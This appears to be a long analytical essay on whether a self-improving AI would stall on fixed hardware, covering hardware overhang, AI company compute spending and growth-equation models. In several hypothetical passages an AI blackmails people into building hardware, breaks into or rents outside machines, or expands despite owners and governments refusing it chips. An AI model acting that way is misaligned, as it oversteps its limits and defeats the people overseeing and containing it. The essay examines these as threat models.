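Another reader asked about a program that designs a new machine and uses money or blackmail to get people to build it. The new machine might have an automated chip factory attached, so that later programs could change their hardware without help. The sceptic replied that people would still be part of the process, and that if each improvement took years, the rest of the world would improve in the meantime.

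The questioner then granted that if existing hardware cannot support software able to design a fully automated chip factory, people will have to take part in every round of improvement until better hardware can, and in one more round after that. In that last round, people would presumably build the factory. But the questioner was less sure than the sceptic that existing hardware was too weak.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that designing the factory requires an intelligence of 1,000, the software ceiling on today's hardware is 100, and the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If people double the hardware every two years, the ceiling is 800 after six years and 1,600 after eight. The system can then design the factory. If people need two more years to build it, they will have been involved for ten years. The system may have stalled five times in that period, four times until people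 delivered more hardware and once until they finished the factory.

The sceptic objected that designing a factory is much easier than building one. An automated factory would need robots far more flexible than those of the time and would have to make many things besides chips. Building it would require getting a great many details right, and a system only somewhat more intelligent than people would lack some of the relevant facts and make expensive mistakes.

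Another person suggested that a system could put off building hardware. It would first take what resources it could from the internet, and its early improvements would probably all be to software. It would turn to new hardware only when it was intelligent enough to find the work simple. The sceptic asked how anyone could know that software had so much room for improvement. A program must eventually make full use of its hardware, and the sceptic expected it to get stuck even earlier, when finding the next improvement required more intelligence than the system had.

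That last reply closely resembles the 1998 argument for a stall, although the sceptic used it to predict slow growth with human help. The suggestion that hardware can wait does not answer it, because it assumes that software improvements alone can make the system intelligent enough to expand its hardware. The suggestion also treats the internet's computers as free, as Yudkowsky did in 1998. The point about construction is stronger, since factories take time to build however good the design is. But that delay limits only the speed of improvement and gives no reason to think that improvement would end.

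### Hardware overhang

If intelligent software arrives late enough, the machines it needs may already exist, contrary to the sceptic's assumption that it would soon need hardware that did not. Anders Sandberg (2010) set out this possibility in *Why early singularities are softer*, after giving a talk with Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group.

Sandberg and Shulman started from a common argument that computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI would follow within thirty years, and an intelligence explosion would come after that. They thought the weak step was the one from cheap computers to human-level AI. Since 1970, computing power had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments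 that have to happen in sequence. If so, ten thousand researchers working for a year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten years.

The timing of an intelligence explosion affects how sudden it is. If the software is fairly easy to write, people will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough hardware to run it. That AI will need nearly all of its makers' computing power, so it cannot run many more copies of itself, and its growth will initially depend on the supply of new machines. If the software is hard to write, hardware will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, they will have far more computing power than one AI needs. This surplus, called the hardware overhang, would let the AI run many copies of itself, or faster or larger versions, almost immediately.

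Suppose the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, and the software insight needed for human-level AI comes twenty years after a large project could first afford the hardware to run one. The same budget would then pay for about a thousand copies instead of one. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual explosion and pessimists a late, sharp one. He also concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and gradual. He considered the late, sharp kind more dangerous because society would have little warning and developers would have strong incentives to neglect safety.

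An overhang makes a stall less likely in two ways. If the spare hardware belongs to the system's owners and they let the system use it, the system starts with a larger compute budget and a higher software ceiling. If it belongs to other people, the compute budget stays the same but the hardware threshold falls, because the system can expand by renting or breaking into existing machines and doesn't need a new kind of chip. Either benefit ends when the surplus is used up. With a thousandfold overhang, a system can double its hardware about ten times using existing machines, and after that it needs new ones built.

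The leading companies of 2026 look more like Sandberg's early case. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has told investors customers want more computing than it can provide. A system that wanted more chips would have to outbid people who were already using them. However, training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so even an early system has some overhang. By Cannell's figures, the 10,000 GPUs in the training example above would have enough memory to run about a hundred human-level minds. Sandberg's early AI, a single system that uses all of its makers' hardware, therefore seems unlikely if training is what requires the most computing.

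### How much hardware companies are buying

In November 2026 Anthropic updated its prospectus to show $895.4 billion in data centre commitments through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A September draft had put the figure at $518 billion or more over a decade. The totals cover different periods and agreements, so not all of the difference is new hardware.

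Individual deals are also very large. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay the rocket and AI company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers. By October, further agreements with SpaceX had brought the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

Anthropic's accounts show how far revenue from its models covers the cost of this hardware. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, and the last row shows revenue divided by spending on computing.

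| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Part spent on training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.50 | $1.82 |

In early 2025 customers paid half of what Anthropic spent on computers, and investors covered the rest. A year later revenue was nearly twice the computing bill, though the company also had salaries and other costs to pay. Its models had become good enough for revenue to cover the cost of the machines they already used.

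They did not yet earn enough to pay for the machines on order. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals by stated amount would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. Most of the planned expansion therefore depends on people's belief that future models will bring in much more.

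Anthropic buys computing capacity twelve to eighteen months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2025, it announced a deal for as many as a million of Google's chips, which would add more than a gigawatt of computing power by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. If a model had reached its software ceiling in the summer of 2026, hardware that the company had already ordered would have been due within a few months.

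A company can also give a stalled system more hardware without buying any, by diverting computers from customers. Anthropic uses the same pool of computers for research and for customers. At least two-thirds of its spending on computing already goes to training, research and internal use, so diverting the rest would increase the budget for those uses by half at most. The company would also lose the revenue that helps pay for its next chips. The extra computing might get a system past a nearby threshold, but the company could do this only once.

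### How the supply could fail

People and firms can end a stall only if they keep supplying hardware, and the stall itself might interrupt that supply. Investors lend money for chips because they expect better models. If the models stopped improving, investors might expect less revenue and lend less just when the system needed more hardware. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade.

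Long contracts protect against this for a while. About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft could not be cancelled or was due regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Hardware would therefore keep arriving for some time after a model stopped improving, even if the company no longer wanted it. But these contracts don't guarantee that the buyer will be able to pay. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing $63 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom for lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom has agreed to cover some of the loss remaining after the equipment is sold, up to about $43 billion. The lenders would recover much of their money and the chips would still exist, but another company might be using them.

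Suppliers have their own interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide Anthropic with computing power while developing rival models, and Anthropic warned that its outside computing could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". CNA reported that Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, were largely cancellable with ninety days' notice.

Physical shortages and regulation could also interrupt the supply. Anthropic listed shortages of chips and data-centre equipment, legal challenges, and delays in getting permits and power connections among its risks. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The order could speed up connections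 as easily as slow them, but it shows that governments already have some control over how quickly companies can add computers, which is the kind of control Benthall recommended for AI.

A failure at one company would probably only delay progress, because its rivals would keep buying chips and could overtake it. An industry-wide failure would be more serious, and the way companies finance their hardware may make one more likely. According to UA.News, Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh noted that suppliers' guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. Even if borrowing ended and hardware stopped growing, the existing chips would remain. A lasting stall for the whole field would require either an agreement among governments to restrict hardware or a very long slump.

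### Growth at the pace of construction

A more basic objection is that outside supply lets self-improvement continue but does not produce the explosion that Good and Yudkowsky described. If a system has to wait for a new data centre before each large gain, it improves only as fast as the construction industry can build data centres, and the sceptic on LessWrong was right to say that this is not an explosion.

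That speed has increased. Anthropic's spending on computing rose 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, doubling about every six months. In 1998, Yudkowsky assumed that computing power doubled every eighteen months. However, spending can rise faster than computing power if prices go up. One company can also grow this quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but all companies together cannot add chips faster than factories make them.

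AI could speed up some of the work. *Weak point in most important century full automation*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts that explosive progress would require automating all but a small set of tasks, because the tasks left to people would otherwise hold back the rest. Suppose a new generation of hardware takes twenty-four months, six to design the chips and eighteen to manufacture and install them. An AI that designed chips instantly would shorten each generation by only a quarter, because manufacturing and installation would still take eighteen months. Even a more intelligent designer could not shorten it further without changing how people do that work.

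However, growth may not stay at a human pace. In the earlier worked example, one fairly small purchase carried a stuck system past the threshold. A series of ordinary purchases could likewise bring a real system to the point where it no longer needs its owners to buy anything, and the last purchase before that point would look much like the others from outside. The view that stalls are temporary is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, because it predicts slow growth only while the system depends on people.

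### A system cut off from outside help

If nobody supplies a system with hardware, the argument for a stall applies in full. This could happen if the owners decide the system is too dangerous to expand, if somebody steals a copy and can run it only on a few machines, or if a war stops chip production.

The hardware threshold is higher the more completely the system is cut off from human help. A system whose owners refuse to buy chips might still be able to earn money online or persuade someone else to help. With no human help at all, it would have to produce hardware from raw materials. The Asterisk discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes AIs mining quartz, turning it into silicon sheets and etching those into chips. One participant considers this a fairly late milestone and suggests a weaker one based on how many people it would take to sustain a given number of AIs.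 If a few hundred willing people were enough, a system could lose the support of nearly everyone else and still expand.

An isolated system's hardware would also wear out, which the 1998 argument omitted. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have less than half of its original chips after seven years. Its software ceiling would fall as its compute budget shrank, so it might eventually become less capable rather than just stop improving. To avoid this, it would have to cross the threshold while it still had most of its machines.

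## Whether shrinking gains stop growth or only slow it

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that software improvements get harder to find as a system uses up the easy ones. A stall also requires a software ceiling below the hardware threshold. Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee a ceiling, because gains can shrink toward zero while their total grows without limit.

### Two ways for gains to shrink

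Suppose two systems each start with an intelligence of 1. The first adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Each gain covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the system gets ever closer to 2 but never reaches it. The second adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, and its total has no limit because there are always enough gains left to add another 1/2. After the first gain, the next two, 1/3 and 1/4, add up to more than 1/2. So do the four after those, from 1/5 to 1/8, the next eight, and every later group that is twice as long as the one before.

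| Gains so far | Adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Adding 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 1.750 | 1.833 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2.083 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.020 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 5.197 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 7.486 |
| Ceiling | 2 | None |

If the hardware threshold is 3, the first system stalls and the second passes it on the tenth gain. If the threshold is 1.9, both pass it within four gains, so the first system's ceiling makes no difference.

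The time the second system takes to reach a given level depends on how many gains it needs and how long each one takes. It needs 82 gains to reach 5 and 12,366 to reach 10. If each gain takes three months, it reaches 5 in about twenty years and 10 in about 3,100 years. If each takes an hour, it reaches 5 in about three and a half days and 10 in about seventeen months. Ord shows that shrinking gains can still produce an explosion if each round of improvement is sufficiently faster than the last. If the first round takes a day and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two days, and the second system passes every threshold before the two days are up. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

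### A growth equation with no ceiling

Economists usually model this sort of growth as continuous, with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the system's capability, $t$ is time, and $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $r$ determines how the speed of improvement changes as the system improves, so that doubling $A$ multiplies the speed by $2^r$. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time. If $r$ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which is what people usually mean by diminishing returns.

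Take $r = 1/2$ and $k = 1$, with $A$ starting at 1. The solution is

$$A = \left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)^2$$

so the time needed to reach a level $A$ is $2(\sqrt{A} - 1)$. The first doubling takes about 0.83 units of time. Each later one takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the eleventh, from 1,024 to 2,048, takes about 26.5. Over the first ten doublings the system's growth rate drops from 100% per unit of time to about 3%. Yet it passes every finite threshold eventually. It reaches a million, for instance, after about 2,000 units of time. This system slows down and never stalls.

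Capability $A$ still grows without limit when diminishing returns are harsher. With $r = -1$, a system twice as capable improves half as fast in absolute terms, and each doubling takes four times as long as the last. In one case that Ord tabulates, the speed of improvement falls exponentially as capability rises. Capability then grows only with the logarithm of time, but it still has no ceiling.

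The general reason is simple. Write $f(A)$ for the speed of improvement at level $A$. A small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the climb from a starting level $A_0$ to a hardware threshold $H$ takes

$$\int_{A_0}^{H} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If a system has 50 points to gain and its speed never drops below a hundredth of a point per day, it will take at most 5,000 days. More generally, if $f$ has no sudden breaks and stays above zero all the way to the threshold, it has a lowest value above zero, so the system reaches the threshold in a finite time. Ord calls the requirement that $f(A)$ be greater than zero at every level from the start upward the positivity condition. He uses it as one of the conditions for explosive growth, but it also separates slowing from stopping, because a system can stall only if its speed of improvement falls to zero somewhere below the threshold.

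### The version for AI research on fixed compute

The equation most often used for AI research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain why growth in technology had not sped up as the number of researchers rose. In Jones's model,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is now the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$, which is greater than zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

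To apply this to a self-improving system, let $A$ be the efficiency of its software and let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is then compute times efficiency, $L = C \times A$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute is fixed, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is a constant, and this is the earlier equation with $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$ and $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Better software supplies more researchers, which raises $r$ by $\lambda$, and harder problems lower it by $\beta$. Growth is explosive if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, $r$ is 1/2, as in the case above. The true values depend on how much improvement fixed hardware allows.

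Compute appears only in the constant, so extra hardware speeds up growth, but growth in this model has no limit with or without it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the compute would cut the time for the eleventh doubling from 26.5 units to 18.7. Because the equation rules out a stall by assumption, a forecast based on it cannot count as evidence that stalls do not happen.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger network in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Part of that growth comes from outside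 software, so the simulation does not show what a system could do on fixed hardware.

### What would make growth stop

Ord points out that standard models like Jones's cannot produce a halt by construction. They treat diminishing returns as working the same way at every scale, so a doubling from a million to two million is harder than one from 1 to 2 but never impossible. He regards this as a by-product of a convenient equation and says that slightly more flexible ones level off easily. The textbook case is logistic growth,

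$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

The first term gives exponential growth. The second, a damping term, is tiny while $A$ is far below $K$ and cancels the first when $A$ reaches $K$. Growth therefore starts out looking exponential and flattens off at $K$. Ord suggests treating other kinds of growth the same way, by subtracting $f(A)^2/K$ from $f(A)$.

Doing this to the example with $r = 1/2$ gives

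$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \sqrt{A} - \frac{A}{K}$$

which reaches zero when $A = K^2$. If $K$ is 40, the ceiling is 1,600. The table shows how long each doubling takes with and without the damping term.

| Doubling | Without damping | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2nd | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 3rd | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| 5th | 3.31 | 3.77 |
| 8th | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| 10th | 18.7 | 62.0 |
| 11th | 26.5 | Never |

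A system with a threshold of 1,000 passes it with or without damping. A system with a threshold of 2,000 stalls only with damping, and during its first three doublings it grows almost as fast as it would without damping.

Ord suggests that damping might occur because a system has less left to improve as it approaches the best possible design, or because its own growing size and complexity hamper it. The second might stop it well short of the best design. Ord also lists the ceilings that self-improvement could reach. He does not discuss whether more hardware would raise each of them, so the last column is an inference from his descriptions.

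| Ceiling | Why it exists | Would more hardware raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems | No |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | Even the best algorithms and machines have limited matter and energy to use | Yes, if there are more resources to be had |
| The kind of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Yes |
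| The kind of algorithm | The best neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same compute | Probably |
| Training data | The available data lack information about many subjects | Only if the system can use the hardware to produce the missing data |
| The starting AI | Its own limitations may stop it before any of the others do | It depends on the limitation |

It is easiest to imagine the last of these lying below the hardware threshold, because a system could hit it very early, as EURISKO probably did. But it also has the weakest connection to hardware.

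On strictly fixed hardware there must be a ceiling, because a machine with a finite memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, and one of them is the best. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, considers a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be two to the power of ten trillion possible models. A data store built with present-day technology to hold all of them would be so large that light would need far more time than the universe has existed to cross it. Trammell uses this to show that a system cannot try every possible model. Because the number of programs is still finite, the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$ must fail at some level on any real machine,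 but the calculation does not show whether that level is above or below the hardware threshold.

Whether growth appears to stop can also depend on the measure. Ord gives the example of a system that makes mistakes less and less often. The average time between its failures can grow without limit, while its success rate on the same work can only approach 100%. In the research equation, $A$ is efficiency, which could keep rising while the system's skill at some part of chip design levelled off. If expanding its hardware depended on that part, the system would stall even though the model showed endless growth.

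### What early results can settle

In August 2026 Ord warned that returns measured over a finite period cannot show whether growth will become explosive without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Explosive growth depends on how the system improves at every level up to infinity, and better returns later can make up for poor ones earlier. The same warning applies to a stall, which depends on whether improvement falls to zero anywhere below the threshold. Measurements from levels the system has already passed do not show whether this will happen at levels it has yet to reach.

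A very small difference in how quickly gains shrink can decide whether growth has a ceiling. A system that starts at 1 and adds 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If the bottom of each fraction is raised to the power of 1.01, the first gain drops only from 0.5 to 0.497, and the total after a thousand gains drops from 7.49 to 7.25, but the system can never exceed about 101. No realistic test of intelligence is precise enough to tell two such systems apart.

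Ord still thinks measurements are useful. If doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, that is some evidence for an explosion, and if it less than doubles the speed, that is some evidence against one. He also recommends checking whether these returns are rising or falling, and how far the time for each round can shrink. For detecting a stall, the trend in returns is probably more informative than their level. In the table of doublings, an observer who saw only the fifth doubling could not tell that anything was wrong. But the eighth takes nearly four times as long as the fifth, whereas steady diminishing returns would have made it take about 2.8 times as long. An observer who saw both would have some reason to suspect a ceiling.

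### The argument that good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-developed argument from diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving systems will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. To refute that claim, he only needs to show that growth would slow down, and most of his evidence shows this.

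He compares research to fishing in a pond where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research into computer chips fell eighteenfold. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because the industry spent far more on research. If results are proportional to effort, a research programme of the 1971 size would have needed about thirty-six years to achieve the doubling that the 2014 industry achieved in two.

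These are all slowdowns, because productivity fell a long way in the three fields but did not reach zero in any of them. They still suggest that growth on fixed hardware would be slow, because a system with a fixed compute budget cannot offset falling productivity by spending more, as the chip industry did. It can only get more research out of the same machines by making its software more efficient.

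Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks comes closer to a stop. An algorithm has many parts, and if nine-tenths of its work can be sped up but the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. The formula is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

where $s$ is how much faster the improvable parts become. Making them ten times as fast speeds up the whole 5.3 times, a hundred times gives 9.2, and a thousand times gives 9.9. This is a true ceiling, of the same sort as adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It holds only while nobody finds any way to speed up or avoid the remaining tenth. Even a modest improvement there raises it: if that tenth ran twice as fast, the limit would be twenty.

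It also limits how fast research can go, rather than what research can achieve. If the slow part is a step such as running experiments, and research can never go more than ten times as fast as it does now, progress can continue at ten times the present pace for as long as there is anything left to discover. Thorstad writes in his summary that a single bottleneck could "halt an intelligence explosion", but a great deal of ordinary growth could still follow. Ord makes a similar distinction, in which growth levels off only if capability itself is capped, and a cap on how fast capability can rise leaves growth linear or exponential.

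Trammell describes another limit on speed. Researchers can use one another's help only as far as they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results, so Trammell finds it implausible that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast, as standard models assume. No number of present-day engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Some experiments also have steps that must happen in order, and extra chips let a system run more experiments at once without shortening any of them. Better tools can raise the limit, and if they improve fast enough, an explosion can still happen. If they improve too slowly, growth may settle at a steady rate. Where returns would otherwise be explosive, Trammell's worst case is therefore that growth continues exponentially rather than stalling.

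Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential increases in computing produced only linear improvements. Even taken at face value, linear improvement is growth at a constant pace, without limit. Ord points out that chess ratings are themselves logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points improves the odds of beating a given opponent about tenfold, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Changing scales can turn fast growth into slow growth, but it cannot create a ceiling, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit.

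Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by noting how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show that high returns will last. World population shows how such an extrapolation can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the curve to infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad's objection also applies to sceptics, because falling returns at one level of intelligence do not prove that the next level has none.

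### Newman's case for convergence

The software engineer Steve Newman argued in 2023 that the feedback loop in self-improvement might converge instead of running away. He gave the example of a future model with an IQ of 180 that designs one with an IQ of 190. That model designs one with an IQ of 195, and the series approaches a limit of 200. Shrinking gains would then stop growth and not only slow it, since no later model would ever pass 200.

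The gains in Newman's example halve each time. If they were 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 instead, the fourth gain would take the series past 200. Newman said only that nothing in mathematics rules out convergence, which is correct, and did not claim to know which pattern would hold.

Newman's other examples include both hard limits and poor returns. A forest fire stops when it has burned all the fuel, and smartphone sales level off once nearly everyone has one. AI that learns from a limited supply of human writing could reach a similar limit. Newman also describes a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and could pay $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process would save $300,000 a year and take over sixteen years to recover its cost, so the company will probably put the money to better use elsewhere. A system confined to fixed hardware might have no better use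 for its computing time, and could go on making improvements that took sixteen years to save as much computing time as they used.

In AI research itself, Newman expected a slowdown more than a stop, because a huge workforce of AI researchers would have more ideas than it had the computers to test. He could imagine progress doubling in speed for several years, or self-improvement only maintaining the existing pace. He also expected any explosion to be further off than many people thought, but the system does not get stuck in either forecast.

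The LessWrong essay *Why AI may not foom* sorts possible improvements into tiers, starting with those that give the most improvement for the work involved, so that completing each tier doubles the quality of the software. A system that has doubled in quality works twice as fast, so the doublings come at a steady rate if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, and slow down if each takes more than that. With 2.8 times as much work per tier, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, as in the example with $r = 1/2$. Growth stalls only if there is a tier that the system cannot complete with any amount of work. Sceptics mostly have evidence that later tiers are harder, which is not evidence that such a tier exists.

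### When a slowdown is as good as a stop

The same essay shows how slow even steady exponential growth could be. In its example, the first AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers arrives after eighty years of human work on the software. The AI then adds another year's worth of progress each year, which improves the software by 1/80, or 1.25%. At that rate, the software takes about 55 years to double in quality (the essay's own figure is 58). Such a system has no ceiling or diminishing returns, but anyone who watched it for a decade would be inclined to say it had stalled.

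A slowdown can amount to a stop in practice if the threshold is far enough away. The table compares four systems that start at 1, initially gain one point a year, and have no ceiling.

| Threshold | $r = 1/2$ | $r = 0$ | $r = -1$ | Speed falls exponentially with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 9 years | 50 years | 8,100 years |
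| 100 | 18 years | 99 years | 5,000 years | About $10^{43}$ years |

If the threshold is only twice the starting level, diminishing returns have little time to build up, and even the most severe delay the system by less than a year compared with the mildest. If it is a hundred times the starting level, gains become so small that two of the four systems effectively never reach it, even though their growth has no mathematical limit. Whether such a limit exists therefore matters less than it might seem.

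Whether a slowdown counts as a stall also depends on the time horizon of whoever is judging it. Suppose a system needs four years to pass the threshold by itself. For a company that orders its chips twelve to eighteen months ahead, that is a stall, because new hardware will arrive long before the system could have obtained any. For a government that hopes to contain the system indefinitely by denying it chips, the same delay means the policy fails after four years. The government needs either a true ceiling or a slowdown long enough that circumstances change before it ends.

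Worn-out hardware can turn a slowdown into a complete stop. One example is an isolated system that follows the research equation with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, starting with an efficiency of 1 and an improvement rate of 1 per year. If its chips last forever, its efficiency grows without limit. But if 10% of its remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, research slows and efficiency never rises above about 110 times its starting level. Total AI labour, which is efficiency multiplied by the remaining compute, peaks at a little over eight times its starting level after about eleven years and then declines. If the system needs ten times its original labour to get more chips, it will never get them, although with durable hardware it would have reached that level in a little over four years.

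## How much improvement fixed hardware still allows

Better software can improve any machine with a finite memory only up to a limit. Nobody has measured that limit, which could lie just above the abilities of today's systems or millions of times higher. Researchers have instead measured how fast AI software improves and how much research each improvement takes. They use the results to estimate what AI could achieve if it did the research itself on a fixed set of computers.

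### The returns to software research

One of the best-known estimates comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They assume that AI can do every part of AI research and that hardware then stays fixed. In their toy example, the hardware can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then eighteen), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings get shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

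The returns to research are the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. In the previous section's research equation, this number is $\lambda/\beta$. Progress accelerates if it is above one and slows down if it is below one. The table shows how long software would take to improve if the first doubling took a month and the returns stayed constant.

| Returns to research | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
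|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

Returns below one rule out an explosion. But with returns of 0.7, a system would still become about a thousand times as efficient in less than five years, which might be more than enough to make it intelligent enough to expand its own hardware.

To estimate the returns, Eth and Davidson divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose by about 28% a year while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives returns of 4. They put little trust in this figure. For image recognition, they cite Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for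 programs that solve logic problems.

These figures leave out gains that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. They also leave out most new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the figures too low by a factor of up to two. Their best guess is that returns are currently between about 1 and 4.

They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical figures come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year. New hardware may have let researchers find easy improvements that work only on larger systems, and these would run out if hardware were fixed. They chose the size of the cut by judgement rather than calculation. The cut also moves the lower end of the range from the threshold for an explosion to a severe slowdown.

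Long training runs are another obstacle, since leading models train for months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten the runs. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to twenty days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Training time matters even less to whether improvement stalls, because a system that needs twenty days for each version can still reach its ceiling.

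### Newer estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is wide, and in two of the areas it extends well below one.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate what these values would mean for the speed of AI progress. If returns stayed at this level after full automation and no other obstacle arose, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. By then software would be several hundred times as efficient as at the start, so the forecast holds only if the ceiling on software efficiency is at least that high.

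The calculation uses a $\lambda$ of 1.40, but Jones's model limits $\lambda$ to one. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. It seems likelier that something other than the researchers, most obviously growing compute, was speeding up progress. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that returns on fixed hardware would be lower than the historical data suggest. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

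*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, GovAI, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that earlier models had merged. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. A software intelligence explosion needs both, because efficiency gains alone leave research held up by the tasks that still require people, while capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more tasks.

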